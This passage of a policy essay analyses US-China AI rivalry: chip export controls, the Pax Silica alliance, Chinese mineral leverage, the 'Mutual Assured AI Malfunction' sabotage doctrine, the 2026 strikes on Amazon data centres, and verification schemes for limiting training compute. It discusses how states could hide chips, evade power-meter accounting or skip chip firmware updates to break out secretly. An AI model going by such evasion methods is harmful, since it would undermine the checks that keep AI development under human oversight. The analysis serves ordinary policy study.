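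Stricter chip controls could therefore bring diminishing returns unless American laboratories also protect their research. But the controls may still limit how widely China can use the models it builds. Bhandari (2026) argues in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the shortage of chips and equipment has kept Chinese companies busy meeting demand at home and left them less able to sell AI systems in markets such as India. A country that can build a model that matches the frontier but cannot run many copies would gain less from it economically and militarily.

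Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* said the rule would not stop the steady development of AI in China. The newspaper is state-owned and the article contains no measurements, but the experts' prediction is consistent with the small gap between US and Chinese models.

### Pax Silica

A leading power that depends on its allies' factories has to keep those allies on its side. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The name recalls the Pax Romana, a peace under one dominant power.

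ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council counts eleven. India signed in February 2026, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June. By August there were 25 signatories. Another 10 or more countries may be loosely involved, since 35 had signed a separate statement on access to AI.

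The declaration seems to bind its signatories to very little. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply chain security. Bhandari quotes a promise to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, but says the details were still missing in March. Neither account mentions a duty to adopt US export controls. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, were taking part without having signed when the Atlantic Council described the group earlier in 2026.

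Like the leader in Kindleberger's theory, the United States offers Pax Silica's members some benefits, including help with buying American AI products. But members cannot count on easy access. The chip rule of November 2026 imposed new licensing requirements on Singapore, a founding signatory, and Holland & Knight warns that it will also immediately disrupt chip designers in Israel, another founder, unless the US government has already approved them. Allies that face such restrictions without warning have a reason to keep other suppliers available, including Chinese ones.

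### China's leverage through minerals

China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use gallium and antimony in products from semiconductors to military equipment. The newspaper reports that Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

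China has suspended its strictest measures but can restore them. It paused the wider rare-earth controls until 10 January 2027 and the mineral ban until 27 January. The analyst Bonnie Glaser told Voice of America that exporters still need licences and that China still forbids sales to US military users.

Each government can therefore damage the other's AI industry, which may be why both have been cautious. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry extended the pause on the mineral ban.

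This mutual dependence may not last, and whichever country ends its dependence first will have less reason for restraint. China is building up its chip industry, while Pax Silica aims to reduce its members' reliance on Chinese minerals. The Atlantic Council thinks Australia and India cannot supply enough minerals on their own, so the United States will probably remain vulnerable for some time.

### Does denial make relations more stable?

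Supporters of chip controls argue that denying rivals chips gives the leading power more time. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team with a large enough lead can be careful and still win. But the controls do not require American developers to use the extra time for safety, and those developers also race against one another.

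Chip controls could also give Washington something to trade. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that stopping further export controls is very important to China and is one reason to preserve Xi's relationship with Trump. However, a president can only trade away controls he has the power to lift. If Congress writes them into law, China will find them harder to negotiate away, but the president will have less to offer in return for Chinese restraint.

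Critics reply that denying chips to a rival looks hostile. The Chinese commerce ministry said the November rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, who were about to meet in Shenzhen. Garcia Herrero thinks Chinese officials blame divisions within the US administration, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that Commerce issued. That interpretation makes the rule seem less like a settled plan to keep China down, but it also gives Beijing less reason to trust the president's promises, because other officials might undermine them.

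So far China has responded to chip controls with trade measures and diplomacy, without attacking anyone. This is encouraging, but it may be partly because the controls have let so many chips through. In Powell's bargaining model, the danger depends on how much power a state expects to lose, and Chinese laboratories have stayed only months behind. Controls that let no chips through, imposed just as AI progress was accelerating, would give China a much stronger reason to attack.

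The critics' other main argument is that denial speeds up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. Huang told Congress that keeping Nvidia out would give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. China's limits on H200 imports weaken this argument, since Beijing seems willing to protect Huawei even when Nvidia is allowed to sell. Huang also assumes that selling older chips would make China dependent on American suppliers again, and the limits suggest that it will not. China still looks far from self-sufficient, because it is unlikely to produce replacements for ASML's best machines before the end of the decade. Controls may therefore keep China behind for several years but leave the United States with much less leverage afterwards.

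Taiwan is the most dangerous part of the dispute. A war that stopped production at TSMC would cut off the source of nearly all leading AI chips. Without controls, China would lose those chips along with everyone else. The more the controls exclude China, the less it would lose from such a war, and the more attractive a blockade might seem to a government that feared an American lead. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the November rule.

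Supporters reply that a war over Taiwan would harm China far more than losing access to chips, and that seizing Taiwan's chip factories would achieve little because they depend on foreign machines, parts and maintenance. China's claim to the island is also much older than the AI race. In Global Times (2026), the Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo says Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability, but he is referring to Taiwanese independence and does not mention chips. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to cause a war over Taiwan by themselves. They could still influence the timing if Beijing already wanted to act and thought its position was getting worse.

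A rival might be less alarmed by a fixed delay in getting chips than by an open-ended ban. Trump's remark about Blackwell chips suggests that China could buy American chips once newer ones had replaced them. China would then stay behind, but it would know roughly how far behind and could expect its computing power to keep growing. However, Beijing has little reason to plan around this, because so far it is only an offhand comment by a president whose term ends in January 2029, and Congress is considering a law that could prevent the sales.

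## Can threats of sabotage hold every side back?

Chip controls slow a rival's whole AI industry, but they cannot stop a dangerous project that already has enough chips. A government that feared such a project could threaten to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) centres on this threat and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage, and if every state expected this, none would make such a bid.

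### How the scheme would work

A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival might dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and that the AI might endanger everyone if it didn't. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a great power would disable the project before its completion. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and think it already exists because large AI projects are easy to attack and states have strong reasons to attack them. They also recommend MAIM as a policy, and want governments to make it more orderly.

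The possible responses escalate from spying and covert interference with training runs to physical damage to data centres. Delaney adds missile strikes and even nuclear weapons, though he thinks China would be much less likely to use the harsher methods. Starting with small steps would leave time to negotiate before a war.

The scheme's supporters do not expect it to be stable without further work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, want governments to tell each other which actions would provoke which kinds of sabotage, and to keep discussing where the limits are. They also want governments to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed. The original proposal recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and finding ways to distinguish a threatening project from a data centre that serves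 ordinary customers. A basic version needs no treaty, but a more stable one would include verification. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can prevent conflict for some years, until states can move to something more reliable.

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He multiplies three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China would fear an American superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay the United States by six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. The last two affect each other, since China is more likely to attack if it expects Washington to give way.

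### Who would threaten whom

A leading power could use threats of sabotage to keep order among weaker rivals. The United States might warn, for example, that it would disable any foreign project that let AI systems design their own successors without human supervision. But a rival that is far behind is hardly seeking dominance, so it would probably see the threat as a way to protect an American monopoly. The threat is easier to justify if the danger is that the rival will lose control of its AI, because that could harm everyone no matter who was ahead.

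Most of the debate is about threats from weaker rivals against the leading power. The leader is closest to superintelligence, so its projects would be the first targets. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence would invite disabling attacks. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI industry might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

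MAIM would therefore limit the leading power that is supposed to keep order. That power could stay ahead, but it could not use its lead to protect itself from sabotage. It would have to leave its data centres exposed and slow down just when its advantage might grow fastest. This would partly solve the commitment problem, because rivals would not have to trust American promises as long as they could disable American AI. But a leader that vulnerable might be unable to stop a determined rival. A leading developer would be worse off than a state, since it could become a target without any say in whether its government gave in.

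The United States might refuse these limits. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, and that negotiating under a Chinese threat could look like giving in to blackmail. The United States could instead protect its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits.

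### Can rivals see each other's progress?

MAIM works only if governments notice a dangerous project in time. Arnold (2025) thinks they often would not, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than American frontier models. Progress might also be too fast for intelligence services to follow, and they would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a rival's research can often steal it.

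Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress would be dangerous. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, and American officials ordering sabotage because they assume China is racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a new kind of model and let China gain a decisive lead. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it, which would make both errors more likely.

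Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also note that most laboratories have lax security, so a well-resourced state can find out a lot. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rivals easier to observe. But if a government has prepared to sabotage its rivals, a false report is more likely to lead to an attack.

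### When would a state act?

AI development has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch. A leading power could add chips and automate its research so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja propose one threshold, which they call an *intelligence recursion*. In a recursion, AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, whereas today they assist human researchers. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections it would take months or years, and that governments could also agree on earlier thresholds if they could verify them.

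They also argue that threats can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft.

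Both examples involve plainly hostile acts. A state that crashes a power grid knows it is attacking someone, but an AI company that automates more of its research may think it is just doing business. A foreign government would struggle to judge how far a laboratory had moved from using AI to assist its research to automating it fully. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks failed, a small act of sabotage could signal that a rival had gone too far. Signaling this way is dangerous, and it cannot work if the victim does not know who was responsible.

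### Would sabotage work?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that either country could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons, because the other has hundreds of AI-related targets. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere, and may eventually be able to spread a training run over many sites.

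Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in facilities so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. The supply chain for advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research. Their argument is strongest for delaying one project, because only a few sites can run the largest training jobs. Stopping a whole country's AI research would require attacking many more sites.

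Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in 2026 provide some evidence. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. CBS News' *Amazon says drones hit 3 of its Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the largest cloud companies.

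Six months after the attacks, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, each of which contains one or more data centres. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard had claimed it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

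These events support the claim that data centres are vulnerable. The sites are hard to hide, and their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders, not missiles, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). But AP also found that the disruption in March was local and limited, and Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. A large AI developer with spare capacity elsewhere could also move its work. The damage spread well beyond AI, causing outages in banking and payments, according to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Sabotage of shared data centres could therefore cause much more harm, and more anger, than the attacker intended.

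The strikes did not test MAIM, because Iran was already at war with the United States and there is no sign that it was trying to stop a frontier AI project. It hit buildings in neighbouring countries, and the Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because of US military work there, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes do weaken one argument against MAIM, which is Wildeford and Delaney's claim that most people considered missile attacks on data centres unacceptable. At least one government no longer does, although it acted during a war, when any retaliation would have come from a country that was already its enemy.

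### Would the threat lead to war?

A peacetime attack on American or Chinese soil would be a much bigger step than Iran's wartime strikes. The victim could treat sabotage as the start of a war, and the saboteur would know this. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and Washington might then dismiss Chinese threats of sabotage as a bluff.

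Rehman and colleagues worry more that governments would carry out their threats too early. Each would study the other's AI programme with growing suspicion, and a misunderstanding could start a war. Arnold describes how such suspicion could escalate, because a state that expected an attack on its own project would want to attack first, and its rival would know this.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the real aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, so sabotage can be a proportionate act of self-defence. They admit that few people yet hold this view, but they expect opinion to change, as it did with mutual assured destruction, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. They also think rational states will escalate anyway unless they cooperate, and that agreed steps would at least make escalation less chaotic.

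Their defence depends on knowing why a rival is building more capable AI. The same project could be a bid for dominance, a commercial product or a precaution against someone else's bid. Both governments could believe they were defending themselves, and an agreed set of steps would not settle which was right.

### Can mutual threats produce restraint?

Some critics argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning no situation in which each side does best by holding back as long as the other does. They say superintelligence could be worth so much that a state would always take the risk. Rehman and colleagues similarly argue that a state that stops its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded.

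A simple calculation shows when the threat could work. Suppose finishing superintelligence would be worth G more to the leading power than holding back. If it races, its rivals disable the project with probability q, which leaves it as well off as if it had held back, minus some extra damage, k. It then does better by holding back if

qk > (1−q)G, or equivalently q > G/(G+k)

If sabotage does no extra damage (k = 0), only certain failure would deter the leader. If the leader's gain from success (G) is 10 and k is 5, the chance of successful sabotage must exceed 67 percent to deter it. If G is 100, the chance must exceed 95 percent. These thresholds are hard to meet because rivals must notice the project, dare to attack it and succeed. Even if each step had an 80 percent chance, the overall chance would be only 51 percent.

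False alarms make restraint less attractive. If a leader that held back still had a one in five chance of suffering the same damage by mistake, the required chance in the first example would rise from 67 to 73 percent. More destructive sabotage would deter better, but rivals might be less willing to carry it out because the risk of retaliation would be greater.

A stable equilibrium is therefore possible, but only if sabotage is reliable and the leader does not value superintelligence too highly. The leader would also gain less from racing if its rivals held back. If this reduced the gain, G, from 10 to 5, a 50 percent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter it. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

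Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". MAIM might therefore gain time, but the next steps would presumably include more serious attacks, so the danger of war would remain.

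### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The table sets MAIM beside nuclear deterrence, drawing mainly on Wildeford and Delaney.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance, with no clear starting point |
| Warning | Missiles are visible in flight | Progress may stay hidden in a laboratory |
| Purpose of the response | To punish an attack | To stop a project before it succeeds |
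| Likely effect | Devastation | A delay of uncertain length |
| Effect of waiting | The ability to retaliate survives | The chance to act may disappear |

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike forces, which let a government wait to find out whether an alarm is false. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may face a superintelligence able to block its attack, so it has a reason to act on doubtful evidence.

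Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on acting first, and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but there a superpower was acting against a much weaker state without nuclear weapons. The comparison supports the idea that a leading power could threaten weaker rivals, but provides little evidence on whether China could safely sabotage the United States.

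### Surviving an attack instead

Mazarr proposes an alternative called *Resilient Equilibrium*, which has four parts:

- **Pledges not to attack.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others.
- **Intelligence.** Washington would watch foreign AI progress closely, along with signs of misuse or loss of control, and improve its ability to trace attacks.
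- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep up in developing and applying AI, so that fear of falling behind never drove it to desperate measures.
- **Resilience.** It would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, keep spare capacity, and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks and other disasters.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. He accepts that there is too little trust for pledges alone to solve the problem, but thinks they could be a basis for further agreements.

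Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy also draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. A country would make its AI industry more resilient and build defences against AI-enabled forces, so that an enemy would gain little from attacking either the industry or the country.

Both strategies would make a hasty attack on the leading power less attractive, but they would do little to protect weaker rivals from the leader. If American data centres could survive any sabotage, China would lose one of its few ways to stop an American bid for dominance, and it might attack before the defences were ready. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic.

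Which approach is safer depends largely on how AI develops. If progress were as gradual as Mazarr expects, rivals would have time to adapt and little reason to feel threatened by resilience. If one state could pull far ahead within months, its rivals would have much more reason to fear a leader they could not disable. Spare capacity and better cyber defence would still protect against criminals and accidents, but states would have to rely more on pledges of restraint.

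According to Delaney, people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want remote data centres with imperfect security, while those who prefer the race should want hardened sites and credible threats of retaliation. He recommends research on verification to both groups, because without verification each party to an agreement would be under pressure to break it before the other did.

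## Could rivals agree on limits and check that they are kept?

Two governments that fear each other's AI programmes could agree to limit them instead of threatening sabotage. Each would then need *verification*, a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement. Some limits would be harder to verify than others, because a large data centre is much easier to find than a new algorithm.

### What an agreement could limit

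One option is to limit the computation used in a single training run. Researchers count this in *operations*, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Computation is easier to define and measure, though it is an imperfect substitute because developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount.

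Governments could also cap the total stock of AI chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft a moratorium on dangerous AI based on compute limits. Inspectors can count chips, but the same chips train models and run them for customers, so a tight cap would hold back ordinary uses of AI too. Dividing the total among countries would be harder still. Keeping current shares would preserve the large American lead, while an equal split would require American companies to give up most of their chips.

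A limit on automated AI research would more directly address the fear that one state might suddenly pull far ahead. It would be very hard to check, because a model doing AI research looks much like a model writing software for a customer. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to detect the training of a new model than forbidden work by an existing one. In August 2025 they did not consider existing models capable enough for undetected work to matter much. AI has since taken on more of the research at American laboratories, so a limit on training alone would now leave more automated research uncovered.

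Limits on military uses are the easiest to agree on. A government can promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, or to have a person approve every major attack, without restricting its companies. But outsiders can't see whether a person or a program made a decision, so rivals have to take most of such a promise on trust.

### A draft agreement in full

Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent superintelligence until developers know how to make it safe. Their team's draft would stop general AI systems from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people went on using existing ones. It sets these limits on training:

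| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. For a run in the middle range, a developer could use only methods on an approved list and would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. The draft allows exceptions for safe applications such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

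To make these limits enforceable, the draft would put nearly all AI chips under supervision. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose this size because 16 H100s, under favourable assumptions, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move the smaller ones into monitored sites and submit a register of the chips' location, type and number. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre and watch broken ones being destroyed.

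The draft also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips, because these would let developers build more capable models within the limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, so governments could track them through interviews and employment records. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the limits in an emergency, but any change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

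Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. If these measures failed, members could act to disrupt a forbidden project. The draft keeps a threat much like MAIM's as a last resort, but adds a shared definition of a violation and a procedure for settling disputes. These additions would reduce the risk of mistaken sabotage. They would do less to restrain the two strongest members, because a council that needs both their votes could hardly punish either. Each would have to rely on its own power to make the other comply.

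Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets, impose costs on industry and create powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest starting with openness and other confidence-building measures. Their case depends heavily on the danger of superintelligence, so a government that thought the danger remote would see little reason to accept these drawbacks.

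### Checking compliance, layer by layer

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into showing that declared computing is what its owner claims and showing that there is no undeclared computing. Undeclared computing might take place in a hidden data centre, or in a known one whose owner reports only part of what the chips do. No single method covers all of this, so the proposals combine several.

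| Layer | What it can detect | What it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Missing or diverted chips | The size and location of a country's stock | Fairly well for new chips, less well for old ones |
| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Little that rivals cannot already see | Probably, down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| On-site inspection | Extra chips and banned training at known sites | Code, data and customers' information | Yes, if the host grants enough access |
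| Reports from chips | Where a chip is and what kind of work it does | Possibly the work itself | Not securely enough |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Who works on what | Yes, but unevenly across countries |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, plans and intentions | Whatever spies can steal | Yes, with unknown gaps |

Counting new chips is feasible because so few factories make them. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. Inspectors can tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large memory and specialised circuits. Chips already in use are harder to account for, because governments would have to search sales records, interview technicians and investigate smuggling. Even the Chinese government may not know where all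 the smuggled chips in China are.

Satellites and electricity records can reveal large undeclared data centres. According to Scher and colleagues, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. These methods reveal little secret information, but they cannot distinguish a banned training run from heavy customer use.

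Inspectors inside the building could learn much more. They could compare the chips with the register, install cameras and sensors, and check the cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables would let a site run models but not train them. Arms control offers many precedents. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving a former missile plant, and sometimes X-ray them, for 13 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

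However, an inspector who reads a laboratory's training code learns how to build its models. The draft agreement would let inspectors study code and data at the facility but not take storage devices away, so they could still remember useful ideas and take them home. Rules for military and intelligence sites would be looser, with less physical access for foreigners. This would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, but it would also make those sites an obvious place to cheat.

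Inspectors might not need to see everything a data centre does if its owner accounted for the work. The owner would declare each job, and a physically secure computer would repeat a sample of the jobs to check that the results matched. Inspectors would then use power meters and other sensors to check whether the declared jobs made up all the work the chips had done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this among the methods that use devices outside the chip. Small meter errors matter at a large site. If inspectors could account for only 90 percent of the work of 100,000 chips, the owner could hide the work of 10,000.

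Chips could eventually confirm their own location or record what kind of work they do. Scher and colleagues cite 2024 research that estimated good versions of this technology were two to five years away, while weaker ones were possible in months. In 2025, they knew of no significant progress since then and thought two to five more years was still the best estimate. They expect owners could bypass today's protections, for example by refusing to update a chip's software. Their draft also mentions a way to switch off chips remotely if inspectors cannot verify compliance. A government would have good reason to worry that a rival might learn how to use it.

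Employees may notice signs of cheating that machines miss, such as a colleague who disappears into a secret project or a manager who asks them to falsify a report. The draft includes protected channels and incentives for whistleblowers. It would also let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government in the room. That person's presence would help prevent abuse but might intimidate the researcher. Whistleblowers are more likely to come forward in a country with a free press and independent courts, so these measures would probably reveal more American cheating than Chinese.

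Governments would continue to gather their own intelligence as well. Cold War treaties such as the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty forbade the parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of observation, and the MIRI draft includes a similar ban. Intelligence can help governments find things that nobody declared, but it is a poor basis for public accusations because a government may have to reveal its sources to prove its case.

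An agreement to limit large training runs could start with the methods that already work, but only if both governments accepted continuous access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues would require chips to stay switched off wherever verification was not good enough. Better devices might make inspections less intrusive later, but they would not reveal undeclared data centres.

### How long would a breakout take?

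How long a secret breakout would take depends on how many chips a state has hidden. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, which is about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed in a common number format. Suppose also that a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the draft's upper limit. A state would then need about 290 days with 10,000 hidden chips, or about 29 days with 100,000.

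Better algorithms shorten these times. The draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

| Algorithms available | Operations needed | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 100,000 chips |
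|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 29 days |
| After one year of progress | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 10 days |
| After two years of progress | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 3 days |
| After a single advance as large as the transformer | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 40 days | 4 days |

A shorter run is harder to catch. If rivals had a 10 percent chance each month of discovering the site with 10,000 chips, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding it during a 290-day run. One year of algorithmic progress would shorten the run and reduce that chance to 28 percent, and two years would reduce it to 11 percent. The site with 100,000 chips would be easier to spot, but rivals would have to find it almost immediately.

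These figures leave out most of what a real project involves. The state would also have to build the data centre secretly, connect the chips closely and test its methods before the main run. These tests can use far more compute than the main run, so a complete project might take several times as long. A state that stole a tested method, or started from an existing model, could skip much of this work.

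The draft's limit of 10²⁴ is easier to break than the one in the example. At the assumed speed, 1,000 hidden chips would pass it in 29 days, and intelligence services might well miss a site that small. The limit is low partly so that a small violation would not produce a dangerous model, but algorithmic progress shrinks that margin. DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computation as the limit allows, a gap that one year of progress would close at the estimated rate. More than a year has passed since Scher and colleagues chose the number, so unless progress has slowed, developers could already train a model of that quality legally. Regular cuts to the limit could restore the margin, but they would bring ever smaller groups of chips under inspection. At the estimated rate, three years of progress would let the unmonitored cluster of 16 chips do in about a month what now takes it two years.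 Restrictions on research are therefore hard to remove from the plan, even though they are among its least attractive parts.

A state could also break out openly, by leaving the agreement and using all its declared chips. That would favour the United States, whose much larger stock of chips could in principle let it finish the same work in a fraction of the time China would need. If each side kept its chips, China would have to rely on American restraint after a collapse, even if verification had worked perfectly until then. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would give everyone much more warning, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues rejected this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

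### The dead zone for arms control

In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI, which they place in a "dead zone". Arms control is easier when a weapon looks different from civilian technology, or when the technology has only a few uses. Nuclear technology has few uses, and outsiders can observe its facilities. Military AI often works the same way as civilian AI, and AI is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. To find out whether a rival was breaking the rules, inspectors would have to look so widely that they would also see its military and economic secrets. Inspections could therefore reveal either too little for governments to trust an agreement or too much for them to accept one, with no level of inspection that avoids both problems.

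This argument is strongest against limits on military uses. Counting chips, for example, could not have shown that US forces were using Anthropic's model in Iran. Large training runs are easier to separate from the rest of the economy, because they need thousands of specialised chips in one place. The MIRI draft avoids part of the dead zone by limiting training for everyone, whatever the purpose. It still faces the problem at data centres that handle both military and commercial work, and whenever inspectors need to see training code.

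Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI distinguishable from other AI instead of limiting AI in general. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as watermarks that others could verify, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Members could then monitor military systems without searching other systems. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for systems that met the standards, shut suppliers that didn't meet them out of valuable markets and help with the cost of compliance.

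A small group of leading states and companies could probably agree faster than the whole world, and a leading power with many of the largest suppliers would have a lot of influence over the group. But members would still have to trust each other to apply the labels honestly. A state planning a surprise attack could use an unmarked civilian model, and a watermark would not stop anyone from using a commercial system to find flaws in a rival's power grid. The group looks more useful for preventing accidents and misunderstandings than for stopping deliberate cheating. States outside it might also see its standards as a way for members to protect their markets.

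### What a leading power adds, and what it must open

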